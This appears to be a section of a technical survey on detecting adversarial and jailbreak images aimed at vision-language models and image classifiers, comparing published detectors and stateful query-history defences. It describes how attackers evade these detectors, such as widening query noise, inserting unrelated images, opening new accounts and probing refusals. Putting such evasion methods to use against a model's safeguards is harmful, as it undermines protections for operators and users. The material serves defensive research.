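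Most results for generative VLMs are accuracies on test sets split evenly between clean and adversarial images, where guessing scores 50%. Huang and colleagues tested NEARSIDE on RADAR, their collection of jailbreak images and clean counterparts. RADAR has three test sets for each VLM, with photographs and harmful texts that differ from those in the training set. NEARSIDE averaged 83.1% on LLaVA and 93.5% on MiniGPT-4, but individual test sets ranged from 71.0% to 100%. The lowest score was on a LLaVA test set, where NEARSIDE caught only 43% of the adversarial images and flagged about 1% of the clean ones. The projections on this test set had shifted relative to the training data. PGD produced the adversarial images for both training and testing, so changing the photographs and harmful texts was enough to make the trained threshold unsuitable.

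PIP reached 97.8% accuracy on InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B when Zhang and colleagues trained and tested it on COCO photographs with the same PGD attack. It caught 96.5% of adversarial images and flagged 1% of clean ones. Accuracy was between 93.3% and 98.5% on six other BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP models, each with its own new classifier.

Fares and colleagues choose MirrorCheck's threshold from clean and attacked images and report accuracy for each attack separately, so their figures are closest to a matched test. Most of their attacks on VLMs aimed to produce a wrong caption or answer. The stochastic version of MirrorCheck scored between 81% and 99% on six VLMs, with the best result on BLIP-2. On a seventh, MiniGPT-4, it scored 67%, while three competing detectors reached 85%. Fares and colleagues had rejected the shortcut of comparing the caption directly with the original image, which scored between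 51% and 62% across all seven models. On two image classifiers, DenseNet and MobileNet, MirrorCheck's accuracy was between 72% and 86%.

Results from different papers are hard to compare. JailGuard, a detector that alters an image in several ways and checks whether the VLM's replies diverge, scored 46% to 58% in Huang and colleagues' tests. Fares and colleagues adapted it for their own tests and obtained 79% to 89%. Huang and colleagues used jailbreak images, while Fares and colleagues mainly used images that cause wrong descriptions. Either this difference in attacks or the adaptation could explain the gap. The 97.8% for PIP and 83.1% for NEARSIDE are therefore not evidence that PIP is the better detector.

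### Attacks missing from the training data

An operator can't know which attack method will be used. To simulate this, Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained their detector on PGD images alone and tested it on the other four attacks. ROC-AUC ranged from 90.1% to 99.8% over the 36 combinations of dataset, encoder and attack. The table gives each attack's average over the nine combinations of dataset and encoder, with MSP for comparison.

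| Attack in the test | Detector trained on the same attack | Detector trained on PGD | MSP, no detector training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 98.4% | 96.8% | 93.9% |
| MI-FGSM | 97.8% | 95.0% | 87.3% |
| CW | 98.1% | 94.5% | 78.1% |
| Flow | 99.6% | 92.8% | 85.3% |

Detection fell most on Flow, although Flow was the easiest attack to detect when the detector had trained on it. The detector scored a clean image above a Flow image in 0.4% of pairs after training on Flow, and in 7.2% after training on PGD. This is plausible because PGD changes pixel values in place, whereas Flow moves them. MI-FGSM is much closer to PGD, and on Tiny-ImageNet the AutoAttack software ran in a fallback mode that was a 20-step iterative attack. Some of the attacks in the test therefore differ little from the PGD attack used in training.

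The averages also don't show that MSP beat the PGD-trained detector in 8 of 12 cases on Tiny-ImageNet. Across all three datasets, MSP beat it in 10 of 36 cases. The trained detector's main advantage is that it never fell below 90%, while MSP fell below that in 15 cases.

Zhang and colleagues tested a single PIP classifier for InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B, trained on PGD images with a budget of 8/255, while changing the attack method, the photographs or the budget. It detected 97.8% of CW adversarial images on COCO and 95.8% on ImageNet. It also detected every adversarial image when the attack targeted the vision encoder instead of the language model's output.

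Weaker perturbations were harder to detect. The same classifier caught 98.5% of adversarial images at a budget of 16/255, 96.5% at 8/255, 82.8% at 4/255 and 38.2% at 2/255. Zhang and colleagues tested every attacked image, even if the model's answer had not changed, so some of the missed images may have been harmless. But small perturbations can still do harm, since CLIP's performance on pet photographs collapsed at 1/255.

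PIP also raised more false alarms on new photographs, flagging 10% of clean ImageNet images, compared with 1% of clean COCO images in almost every test with this classifier. The exception was the COCO test of attacks on the vision encoder, where the reported rate was also 10%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the higher rate on that test to the difference between the training and test attacks. That can't be right for a fixed classifier, because its output for a clean image doesn't depend on which attack is used on other images. The reported results for that test are identical to those on ImageNet, which may indicate a copying error.

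PIP also transferred to images from a real black-box attack in Attack-Bard, a set of adversarial pictures that researchers made to fool commercial chatbots. On 200 of these pictures and their 200 originals, PIP caught 98% to 100% of the adversarial images, with an accuracy of 93.8% to 97.3% on four InstructBLIP models.

Huang and colleagues tested whether NEARSIDE transfers to a new model, but still used PGD to produce all the adversarial images. The direction learned on LLaVA averaged 85.1% accuracy on MiniGPT-4, compared with 93.5% for MiniGPT-4's own direction. The direction learned on MiniGPT-4 reached 69.5% accuracy on LLaVA, compared with 83.1% for LLaVA's own. The precision and recall figures imply that this second transferred detector flagged between 22% and 58% of LLaVA's clean inputs, depending on the test set. It performed better than chance, but that many false positives would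 make it hardly usable at that threshold.

### Attackers who know about the detector

None of the tests above gave the attacker a reason to avoid detection. Research on image classifiers had already shown how much this matters. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) re-examined ten detectors from seven papers, using MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. It considered attackers who didn't know about the detector, those who knew its design but not its trained parameters, and those who knew both.

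Six of the ten detectors performed much worse than their designers had believed, even against a strong attack that was not designed to evade them. All ten failed against attackers with full knowledge of them. Five gave no extra robustness, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Two of the detectors caught at least 98% of adversarial digits when the attacker was unaware of them, but an attacker who knew about them succeeded every time and needed only about 10% more distortion on average than without a detector.

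Carlini and Wagner concluded that the properties these detectors relied on were by-products of particular attacks, not intrinsic to adversarial images. They also found that a detector-aware test can make a weak detector look strong if the attack it uses is poorly designed. Tramèr (2021) reports in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that re-evaluations completely broke many detectors published later.

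Vashagh and Razavi-Far compared their detector with four geometric scores when the attacker took the detector being tested into account. They used a CLIP-style model with a ViT-B/16 encoder and generated new adversarial images for each detector. The table shows the average ROC-AUC over the PGD, CW and Flow attacks.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|
| k-NN | 69.2% | 73.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 69.3% | 73.2% |
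| KDE | 68.9% | 75.2% |
| LID | 65.6% | 64.8% |
| Response profile | 79.3% | 83.8% |

The response-profile detector ranked first on both datasets, but it had done better against the same three attacks in the matched tests with ViT-B/16, averaging 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 98.6% on STL-10. On CIFAR-10, it rated a clean image as more suspicious than an adversarial one in about 1 in 5 pairs, up from about 1 in 200 in the matched tests. The two sets of tests used different sample budgets, which may explain some of the decline.

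These figures may still be optimistic. Vashagh and Razavi-Far say only that the attack included "detector-aware optimization", without giving its objective or number of steps. They also mention an evaluation against adaptive attacks in the abstract and discussion, but the paper has no section on one, and its only detector-aware results are in this comparison. A stronger attack could lower the scores further. It could also change the ranking, because an attack that works well against a simple distance score may not be the best one against a network with 43 inputs.

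MirrorCheck's results against detector-aware attacks look much better. Fares and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the VLM (UniDiffuser) and of every model in the detector's collection, but not of the random choices made for each query. Detection accuracy exceeded 98% with seven or more encoders and was 71% with one encoder and the highest noise level.

However, the test used only ten pairs of an image and a target, with results averaged over three random seeds. A detector that catches ten out of ten independent attacks could still have a true miss rate as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The result is also odd because an attacker who knows about the detector can always use the ordinary attack, so a well-designed detector-aware attack should be at least as hard to detect. Yet MirrorCheck's accuracy was above 98% against the detector-aware attack, compared with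 about 91% to 92% on UniDiffuser against a transfer attack with a similar goal in the ordinary tests with seven or ten encoders. This suggests that the detector-aware attack was weaker than the ordinary one, or that ten pairs were too few to measure the difference.

The main experiments on NEARSIDE and PIP include no detector-aware attack, so their high accuracies apply only to attackers who don't try to avoid detection.

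### Why robust detection is almost as hard as robust classification

Tramèr proved that a detector (a classifier that may reject an input) robust to perturbations of size ε could be turned into an ordinary classifier robust to perturbations of size ε/2. This makes it less likely that detectors have repeatedly failed only because researchers haven't yet found the right signal.

Let f be a classifier with a detector attached. For each image, f returns either a label or ⊥, which means that it rejects the image. Let x be a clean image with correct label y, and let d measure the distance between two images. Tramèr calls f robust on x at distance ε if

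f(x) = y, and f(x̂) is either y or ⊥ for every x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε.

The condition f(x) = y rules out the trivial defence of rejecting everything. The other condition lets f reject an altered image or classify it correctly, but never accept it with a wrong label.

Tramèr uses f to build a classifier h that never rejects. Given a possibly altered image x̂, h works as follows:

1. If f accepts x̂, return the label f(x̂).
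2. If f rejects x̂, search the images within ε/2 of x̂ for an image x' that f accepts, and return the label f(x').
3. If no such image exists, return a random label.

Suppose f is robust on x at distance ε, and an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to obtain x̂. If f accepts x̂, the label must be y, since x̂ is well within ε of x. If f rejects x̂, any image x' found in the search satisfies the triangle inequality:

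d(x, x') ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x') ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

So x' is also within ε of the clean image, and f can accept it only with the label y. The search always succeeds because f accepts x, which is within ε/2 of x̂. Therefore h always returns y.

For example, suppose f is robust at 8/255 and the attacker changes each pixel value by at most 4/255. If f rejects the changed image, h searches the images up to 4/255 away from it. Those images differ from the clean photograph by at most 8/255, a range in which f makes no undetected mistakes. The argument applies to each image separately, so if f is robust on 90% of images at 8/255, h is robust on at least 90% at 4/255.

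Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Conversely, one can turn a classifier robust at ε/2 into a detector robust at ε by rejecting any image within ε/2 of one that the classifier labels differently. To fool this detector, an attacker would need an altered image x̂ whose whole neighbourhood has the same wrong label. But the robust classifier correctly labels an image halfway between x̂ and the clean image x, so the detector rejects x̂. The detector also rejects clean images on which the classifier isn't robust, so its accuracy on clean images may fall.

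The search in step 2 makes the classifier h impractical. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and a change of up to 4/255 leaves nine options for most of them. An exhaustive search would have to check about 10²⁹³¹ images, and no known faster method guarantees an answer when f is a deep network.

Even so, the theorem can be used to check claims about detectors. Tramèr gives the example of a hypothetical detector with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. It would imply a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, when the best known result without extra training data was about 79%. When Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors, the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. None of the 12 papers reported such a breakthrough. More likely, their tests used attacks that were too weak.

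Tramèr argues that even an impossible amount of computation is unlikely to explain how h could be robust, because nobody knows how to gain robustness from extra computation alone. Evidence points to a shortage of training data as the main limit, and constructing h takes no more training data than f. Results for certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee, also fit the theorem. On CIFAR-10, one certified detector had a provable error rate within 3% of the rate obtained by applying Tramèr's construction to the best certified classifier.

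A useful detector is still possible under the theorem. Because h requires so much computation, an efficient robust detector could exist even where no efficient robust classifier does. Proofs that robust classification is computationally hard therefore don't show that robust detection is. The theorem also assumes an attacker who finds the worst image within the budget. It is compatible with PIP catching 96.5% of ordinary PGD images, because that result doesn't cover images designed to avoid PIP.

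The theorem applies directly to a CLIP-style model with a fixed list of captions, because such a model is a classifier. For a generative VLM, someone must first define which answers count as correct. Given such a definition, if MirrorCheck stopped 98% of the strongest attacks within its budget of 8/255 while accepting almost all clean images, then a captioning system almost as robust at 4/255 would have to exist. Fares and colleagues don't claim to have found one, which is another reason to run a larger test of MirrorCheck.

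The proof also requires f to depend only on the current image, so it does not directly limit a detector that uses earlier queries.

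## How does a stateful detector recognise an attack from past queries?

A stateful detector looks for signs that someone is building an adversarial image by trial and error. It works only if attackers can't avoid sending related queries and ordinary users seldom send them. The five detectors described here all protect image classifiers, even the one that uses CLIP's encoder to compare queries.

### Why a query attack leaves a trail

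A query attacker can't compute the gradient and estimates it from the model's answers to noisy copies of an image. Let L(x) be the score that the attacker wants to raise, such as the probability of a wrong class. To find out whether a noise pattern u raises it, the attacker sends two altered copies of the current image x and computes

slope along u ≈ [L(x + σu) − L(x − σu)] / 2σ,

where σ sets the strength of the noise. The estimate is accurate only if L changes in nearly a straight line between the two copies, so σ has to be small. One pattern also reveals little about an image with thousands of pixel values. The attacker therefore has to try many random patterns before each small change to the image. According to Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, the label-only attack HopSkipJump (HSJA) spends 96% of its queries on estimating gradients.

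The NES attack, which estimates gradients using "natural evolution strategies", can send queries that are very close together. By default, its label-only version tries four noise patterns per step and sends 50 copies for each, making 200 queries before the attack changes the image. The noise is about 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, or a quarter of one brightness level.

An attack's queries resemble one another, even when they don't resemble the photograph that the attacker wants to alter. To make a model label a cat photograph as a bus, the label-only NES attack starts with a picture of a bus and gradually turns it into the cat while keeping the label "bus", so the early queries look like buses. Li and colleagues, who designed the detector Blacklight, found that consecutive queries in attacks on an ImageNet classifier were, on average, 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of ordinary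 images.

Li and colleagues call this similarity an invariant of query attacks. They argue that the finished image must lie close to the source photograph, so the attacker has to submit at least two similar images. But the perturbation budget limits only the distance between the finished image and the source, not the distances among the queries in between, and the attacker need not submit the source at all. The queries stay close together because the attacker needs accurate slope estimates, but some attacks tolerate rough ones. Chen and colleagues found that label-only NES still worked reasonably well when they raised the radius of its sampling noise from 0.001 to 0.064, which increased the average distance between an image and its 50 nearest sampled copies from 0.032 to 2.32.

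A detector therefore has to recognise related queries even when the attacker spreads them out.

### Chen and colleagues: average distance to 50 neighbours

The first stateful detector for adversarial images handles each new query as follows:

1. A similarity encoder E turns the image x into a vector of 256 numbers.
2. The detector finds the k = 50 vectors in the account's history that are closest to E(x) and averages their distances: d̄(x) = (1/k) Σⱼ ‖E(x) − eⱼ‖₂, where e₁, …, eₖ are the 50 nearest vectors.
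3. If d̄(x) is below a threshold τ, the detector raises an alarm. Otherwise, it adds E(x) to the history and waits for the next query.
4. After an alarm, the detector clears the history and the operator cancels the account.

The history covers either a fixed period or a fixed number of recent queries. Chen and colleagues set the threshold τ so that 0.1% of the training images would raise an alarm if one user sent them all in random order.

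Stateful detectors use an encoder because distances between raw pixels are easy to manipulate. Shifting or rotating a picture slightly changes most of its pixel values, so an attacker could use small movements to make each near-copy look new. The encoder should give both versions similar vectors. Storing vectors also means the operator doesn't have to keep users' pictures.

Chen and colleagues train the encoder on two kinds of image pairs. A positive pair contains a training image i and an altered version p of the same image. A negative pair contains two different images, j and n. The contrastive loss is

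ℓ = ‖eᵢ − eₚ‖² + max(0, m² − ‖eⱼ − eₙ‖²),

where each e is the encoder's vector for that image and m is a margin, which they set to √10. The first term penalises any distance within a positive pair. The second penalises a negative pair only if its vectors are closer than m. Suppose the positive pair is 1 unit apart and the negative pair is 2 units apart. The loss is 1 + (10 − 4) = 7. If training moves the negative pair to a distance of 4, the second term becomes zero and pushing the images farther apart brings no further benefit.

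The encoder starts as a three-layer convolutional network that classifies CIFAR-10 images. Chen and colleagues replace its last layer with one that outputs 256 numbers, then continue training with the contrastive loss. Each positive pair consists of an image and a copy altered by a random change, such as noise, a shift, a rotation, a crop or a change in brightness. The encoder thus learns to ignore changes that an attacker might use to disguise a query. Because it is trained only on CIFAR-10's tiny photographs, an operator who receives other kinds of images needs a new encoder. For that reason, *AdvQDet* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives no ImageNet results for this detector.

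Using 50 neighbours is a compromise. An ordinary query may have one or two close neighbours by chance but is unlikely to have dozens, so a larger k lets the operator raise τ without adding false alarms. A higher τ forces the attacker to space the queries more widely. But a larger k takes more computation and delays the first possible alarm. Chen and colleagues found that the permissible τ rose steeply up to about k = 50 and then levelled off.

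### A trace with two neighbours

The invented example below uses k = 2 and a threshold of 1.5. An ordinary user sends five pictures, including two versions of the same cat photograph.

| Query | Picture | Distances to stored queries | Mean of the two smallest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cat | None stored | – | Stored |
| 2 | Street | 5.0 | – | Stored |
| 3 | Same cat, cropped | 0.6, 4.8 | 2.7 | Passes |
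| 4 | Plate of food | 4.2, 5.4, 4.4 | 4.3 | Passes |
| 5 | Dog | 3.0, 5.2, 3.2, 4.6 | 3.1 | Passes |

Query 3 is very close to query 1 but far from its next-nearest neighbour, so the mean distance stays above the threshold. A detector that used only the nearest record would have raised an alarm at the same threshold.

An attacker sends noisy copies of one photograph.

| Query | Distances to stored queries | Mean of the two smallest | Result |
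|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None stored | – | Stored |
| 2 | 0.3 | – | Stored |
| 3 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4 | Alarm, history cleared, account cancelled |
| 4 (new account) | None stored | – | Stored |
| 5 | 0.4 | – | Stored |
| 6 | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.4 | Alarm, history cleared, account cancelled |

Every query in the attack is a near-copy, but only two of the six raise an alarm, because each new history has to fill up before the detector can raise one. In *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2022) apply the same detector to a different attack, in which an attacker adds a frame of noise to pictures so that a classifier performs a task they choose. They point out that the detector can raise at most one alarm for every k + 1 queries.

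Because the detector clears its history after each alarm, it can raise at most one alarm every 51 queries when k = 50. In the first test by Chen and colleagues, NES set off 6,377 alarms in an average of 325,200 queries, which is almost exactly this maximum. The maximum is only 1.96% of queries, so the rate of under 2% that Li and colleagues criticise results from clearing the history and is not evidence that the encoder failed to capture the similarity between queries. The low rate still matters if accounts are cheap, because the attacker receives answers to the 50 queries before each alarm.

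### Blacklight: fingerprints made of hashes

Blacklight keeps a history of queries from all accounts and needs no trained encoder. Li and colleagues adapted an existing method for finding plagiarised code and similar files, which cuts each file into overlapping pieces and compares the pieces' hashes. A hash function turns its input into a number that looks random, and even a tiny change to the input produces an unrelated number. Two images therefore share a hash only if they contain exactly the same piece.

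For each query, Blacklight makes and compares a fingerprint in five steps:

1. It rounds the pixel values to coarse steps. With steps 50 levels wide, as in the tests by Wang and colleagues, all values from 100 to 149 become the same, so a change from 112 to 116 disappears.
2. It lays the values out in one long row and slides a window of 20 values along it, one position at a time. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values and gives 3,053 windows.
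3. It hashes the contents of each window together with a salt, a random value that only the operator knows.
4. It sorts the hashes and keeps the top 50 as the image's fingerprint.
5. It flags the query if the fingerprint shares more than T hashes with any single stored fingerprint. Li and colleagues analyse T = 25 and T = 40.

Because the hashes look random, sorting them and keeping 50 is like picking 50 windows at random, except that an identical image always gives the same 50. An attacker who doesn't know the salt can't work out which windows Blacklight has chosen and alter only those.

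Suppose a little noise pushes five widely separated values across a rounding boundary. Each value belongs to 20 windows, so 100 of the 3,053 hashes change. On average, about 48 of the 50 hashes in the fingerprint still match, so Blacklight flags the query at either setting of T.

The overlap shrinks quickly as the noise grows, because changing one value changes all 20 windows that contain it. If 3.4% of the values cross a rounding boundary at random, the chance that a window stays unchanged is 0.966²⁰, or about one half, and the expected overlap falls to 25. When pixel values are spread evenly across steps 50 levels wide, an average difference of 1.7 levels between two queries moves that many values across a boundary. Li and colleagues gave most attackers a budget of 0.05, which is nearly 13 levels, so two queries can lie well within the budget and share hardly any hashes. Blacklight matches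 the queries of standard attacks because those attacks use very faint noise, and an attacker who can use stronger noise may escape.

The fingerprint also responds differently to small shifts and rotations than the encoder of Chen and colleagues, which learned to tolerate both. The fingerprint doesn't record where in the picture a window came from, so moving the whole picture sideways by one pixel leaves most hashes intact. A small rotation recalculates nearly every pixel value and can alter most of the hashes.

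The operator can find matches quickly by keeping an index that lists, for each hash, the earlier queries that contained it. Blacklight looks up the new query's 50 hashes and finds the earlier query that shares the most of them. The operator deletes the fingerprints and changes the salt periodically, for example once a day.

### AdvQDet: a CLIP encoder tuned to recognise near-copies

AdvQDet again uses a learned encoder, but starts from CLIP's image encoder, which was trained on far more varied pictures than CIFAR-10 contains. Wang and colleagues adapt this encoder by prompt tuning, which trains a few extra input vectors called "prompt tokens". AdvQDet uses 20 of them, alongside the vectors that represent the image.

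For each training photograph from ImageNet, Wang and colleagues make two altered versions, v and v′, with ordinary changes such as cropping. The training loss for this pair is

ℓ_clean = −log [ exp(sim(v, v′)/T) / Σₖ exp(sim(v, vₖ)/T) ],

where sim is the cosine similarity of the encoder's vectors, the sum runs over the images in the batch, and T is a constant that controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar images. The loss is small when v is much more similar to v′ than to anything else in the batch. Wang and colleagues then attack both versions with five steps of PGD, within a budget of 8/255, and compute the same loss for the two attacked images. The total is the average of the two losses:

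ℓ = ½ ℓ_clean + ½ ℓ_adversarial.

The clean loss trains the encoder to ignore ordinary changes, and the adversarial loss trains it against attackers who choose noise that would make it treat two near-copies as unrelated.

When a query arrives, AdvQDet compares its vector with those of earlier queries from all users. It raises an alarm if the cosine similarity to any of them exceeds 0.95 for CIFAR-10 and road-sign images, or 0.9 for larger photographs. Because one match is enough, AdvQDet can detect an attack on the second query. But without averaging over several comparisons, an occasional harmless near-copy is more likely to cause a false alarm.

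When a query matches a stored one, AdvQDet returns the answer the model gave to the earlier query. If x + σu and x − σu both match the same stored image, the attacker receives the same score twice, so the estimated slope is zero for any noise pattern u. An ordinary user who uploads a photograph again will usually get a suitable answer, since the two pictures are nearly the same. But if the service returns detailed scores, an exactly repeated score could reveal to an attacker that the query matched.

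Wang and colleagues mention VLMs only as a possible future use. A generative VLM would need a different rule for stored answers, because a user may ask several questions about one photograph. The operator would have to store the question with the image and return the old answer only when both match.

### GWAD: angles between successive changes

The detectors so far ask how close a query is to earlier ones. Park and colleagues instead examine how the queries change from one to the next. Their detector, Gradient Watch Adversarial Detection (GWAD), subtracts each image from the one after it:

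δᵢ = xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁.

It then computes the cosine of the angle between successive changes, which Park and colleagues call delta similarity:

DSᵢ = cos(δᵢ₋₁, δᵢ).

Query attacks produce characteristic values because their noise patterns are random and images have many dimensions. Two random vectors with thousands of components are almost certain to be nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length. For random patterns of +1 and −1 on a CIFAR-10 image, a bound that Park and colleagues give implies that the cosine of the angle between two patterns exceeds 0.072 in absolute value in fewer than 1 in 1,500 pairs.

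While estimating a gradient, HSJA sends x + σu₁, x + σu₂, x + σu₃ and so on. The first two changes are σ(u₂ − u₁) and σ(u₃ − u₂). If the patterns all have length 1 and are at right angles, the dot product of these changes is −σ², because only the u₂ terms overlap. Each change has length √2σ, so

DS = −σ² / (√2σ × √2σ) = −0.5.

The score-based version of NES both adds and subtracts each pattern, so it sends the queries x + σu₁, x − σu₁, x + σu₂, x − σu₂. The change from the first query to the second is −2σu₁, and the change from the second to the third is σ(u₁ + u₂). Their dot product is −2σ² and their lengths are 2σ and √2σ, which gives DS = −1/√2, or about −0.707. Any three consecutive queries in this sequence give the same result.

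The noise strength σ cancels out of both calculations. If an attacker increases σ, the queries move farther apart, which can defeat a fingerprint, but the angles stay the same.

Unrelated photographs that arrive in random order also have an average delta similarity of roughly −0.5, by similar algebra. But their values scatter widely, because photographs vary strongly in a few respects, such as overall brightness. An HSJA attack produces a sharp peak at −0.5. It also produces peaks at −1 and 1, as expected from its binary search, which moves the image back and forth along a line.

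GWAD therefore classifies the shape of the distribution. It collects the last 256 values into a histogram with 200 equal bins from −1 to 1 and one more bin for exactly 1. A neural network with six fully connected layers then classifies the histogram as ordinary use or as one of the six attacks in its training data. GWAD is stateful in this report's sense, although Park and colleagues use the word only for detectors that compare the images themselves.

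Filling the histogram takes 258 queries, since each value needs three consecutive images. Some attacks finish sooner. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the Square attack needed only 17 queries on average to fool an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier. Most of the values in the histogram would then still come from queries made before the attack.

GWAD also depends on the order of the queries. If an attacker inserts unrelated pictures between the noisy copies, most of the differences no longer reflect the noise patterns. Park and colleagues address this with GWAD+, which adds a screener in front of GWAD. The screener shrinks each picture to 32 × 32 pixels, marks the edges of objects, and stores the result as 1,024 bits. For two edge maps a and b, it divides the number of bits that differ by the total number of edge bits in both:

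mismatch = |a ⊕ b| / (|a| + |b|).

The screener passes a picture on to GWAD if its mismatch with at least one of the last 100 queries is below a threshold. It leaves out other pictures, so the noisy copies become consecutive again. GWAD+ thus groups queries by image similarity and uses angles to check whether they form an attack.

### QPA: graphs of related queries

An attacker can sometimes keep each query just different enough from all earlier ones to avoid a match. *Query Provenance Analysis for Robust and Efficient Query-based Black-box Attack Defense* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that such an attack still produces many moderately similar queries. Its detector, QPA, links these queries into graphs and assesses each graph as a whole.

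QPA makes each query a node in a graph and draws an edge to the most similar earlier query if their similarity exceeds a minimum. The edge's weight is this similarity, which is the share of hashes the two images have in common. For most datasets, the hashes come from PIHA, an earlier stateful detector that smooths the image and records local texture before hashing.

The queries in an attack form a distinctive graph. While the attacker tests noise patterns around one image, the queries form a star with that image at the centre. When the attacker moves on to an improved image, that image becomes the centre of a new star, linked to the previous one. Li, Zhang and colleagues call this pattern "spread and advance". Ordinary queries form small, irregular groups or stay separate; in one sample the researchers examined, 84% had no links.

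QPA first gives every connected graph an anomaly score, which is the sum of its edge weights. Suppose an attacker sends 200 queries, each with a similarity of 0.3 to its closest predecessor, while an ordinary user uploads two nearly identical photographs with a similarity of 0.9. The attacker's graph has 199 edges and a score of 59.7, while the user's graph has one edge and a score of 0.9. A detector that looks for a similarity above 0.5 would flag only the ordinary user, and the average edge weight would also rank that user as more suspicious. The sum works here only if the minimum similarity for drawing an edge is below 0.3, because otherwise the attacker's queries would not be connected.

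QPA then uses Grubbs's test, a statistical test for outliers, to find unusually high scores. The test statistic is

G = (Y_max − Ȳ) / s,

where Y_max is the highest score, Ȳ is the mean and s is the standard deviation. A score counts as an outlier if G exceeds a critical value that depends on the number of graphs. (Li, Zhang and colleagues print this inequality the wrong way round.) QPA sets aside the outlier and repeats the test until it finds no more.

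A large group of harmless but similar pictures can also receive a high total. QPA therefore passes the outliers to a graph neural network, which learns from both the edge weights and the pattern of connections. Such networks usually take information from nodes, but QPA's similarities belong to the edges, so QPA first converts each graph into its line graph. Each original edge becomes a node, and two nodes are connected if their original edges shared a node. The network has three graph layers and one linear layer. Li, Zhang and colleagues train it separately for each dataset, using ordinary queries and five attack sequences from each attack method.

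The network examines only graphs with more than 15 nodes, because smaller ones show too little structure. Unlike Blacklight and AdvQDet, QPA therefore can't raise an alarm on the second or third query. Waiting gives it more evidence but lets the attacker get a few more answers.

Two further measures keep ordinary queries from joining into large graphs. QPA starts with about 1,000 ordinary images as separate nodes, so a new harmless image is more likely to link to one of these than to another user's query. It also sets the minimum similarity for an edge at the 90th percentile of the similarities among those images. QPA keeps the 20 highest-scoring graphs in memory and moves the others to disk. Every 24 hours, it deletes everything and starts again.

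### What the operator can do after an alarm

Cancelling the account, as Chen and colleagues propose, hinders attackers only if new accounts are hard to get, for example because each needs a valid credit card. It is also the harshest response to a false alarm, which is one reason Li and colleagues reject it for Blacklight.

Cancelling an account immediately also reveals which query crossed the threshold. By opening many accounts and sending carefully chosen images, an attacker could slowly learn which pictures the secret encoder treats as similar. Chen and colleagues suggest waiting to cancel an account until its query count reaches the next power of two. If no account makes more than 2²⁰ queries, cancellation can occur at only 21 points and reveals at most log₂ 21, or about 4.4, bits of information. This delay can let an attacker make up to twice as many queries per account. Spacing the cancellation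 points 10% apart limits the extra queries to 10% but can reveal up to 6.7 bits.

Blacklight and QPA refuse the suspicious query but leave the account open, so an ordinary user refused by mistake loses one answer. But each refusal also gives an attacker immediate feedback. The attacker can try different noise strengths, note which queries the service refuses, and settle on a strength that just avoids detection.

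A service that detects an attack could hide this by returning a false answer. Li and colleagues object that the operator would need extra computation and records to keep the false answers consistent, and would have to avoid giving the attacker a correct answer by chance. Wang and colleagues add that altered scores may still reveal something about the gradient. Returning a stored answer, as AdvQDet does, avoids this because the attacker already has that answer. Wang and colleagues also mention limiting how many queries a suspicious user can make, or how often, though an attacker is likely to notice the limit.

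| Detector | What it stores | What it compares | Whose history | Response to an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | A 256-number vector for each query | Mean distance to the 50 nearest stored vectors | Separate for each account | Cancels the account, at once or after a delay, and clears its history |
| Blacklight | 50 salted hashes for each query | Number of hashes shared with any single earlier query | Shared by all accounts | Refuses the query |
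| AdvQDet | A 512-number vector for each query, and the model's answer | Cosine similarity with the closest earlier query | Shared by all accounts | Returns the stored answer |
| GWAD | The latest images and the last 256 delta similarities; GWAD+ adds edge maps of 100 queries | Shape of the histogram against patterns learned from known attacks | One ordered stream of queries | Raises an alarm and names the likely attack method |
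| QPA | Hashes for each query, and links between similar queries | Total similarity and structure of each graph | Shared by all accounts | Refuses queries that belong to a suspicious graph |

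## How reliably do stateful detectors catch query attacks?

Stateful detectors raise an alarm during almost every standard query attack, often within the first ten queries. But an alarm doesn't necessarily stop the attack, and each of the five designs described above has failed against some attackers, either in its designers' tests or in later ones. All of these tests used image classifiers, so none of the figures below are for VLMs.

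### Counting alarms on CIFAR-10

Chen and colleagues tested their detector on a CIFAR-10 classifier that returned only labels. The attacker had to make the classifier assign a photograph to a randomly chosen wrong class, with an L∞ budget of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two standard attacks were label-only NES and the Boundary attack. The Boundary attack starts from a picture of the chosen class and moves towards the source photograph in small steps while keeping the wrong label. Chen and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the detector and disguised their queries. The table gives averages over successful attempts.

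| Attack | Success rate | Queries | Alarms | Queries ÷ 51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, unmodified | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 | 6,376 |
| Boundary, unmodified | 100% | 14,720 | 288 | 289 |
| NES with the best simple disguise | 55% | 13,500 | 264 | 265 |
| NES with a learned disguise | 76% | 13,400 | 97 | 263 |
| Attack aided by a surrogate model | 14% | 8,192 | 82 | 161 |

The last column gives the maximum possible, one alarm per 51 queries, which both unmodified attacks reached. NES set off 22 times as many alarms as Boundary because it made 22 times as many queries, so the counts don't show that NES is easier to recognise.

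Both attacks succeeded every time because the attacker can switch to a new account after each alarm. The number of alarms therefore measures how many accounts the attacker needs. The Boundary attacker needed 288 to produce one adversarial image.

The learned disguise was the most effective evasion Chen and colleagues found. It reduced the number of alarms to 97, or 37% of the most the detector could have raised, but the attacker still lost nearly a hundred accounts for one image. Much of this detection depended on the similarity encoder. When they replaced it with plain pixel distance, the same attack set off only 12 alarms.

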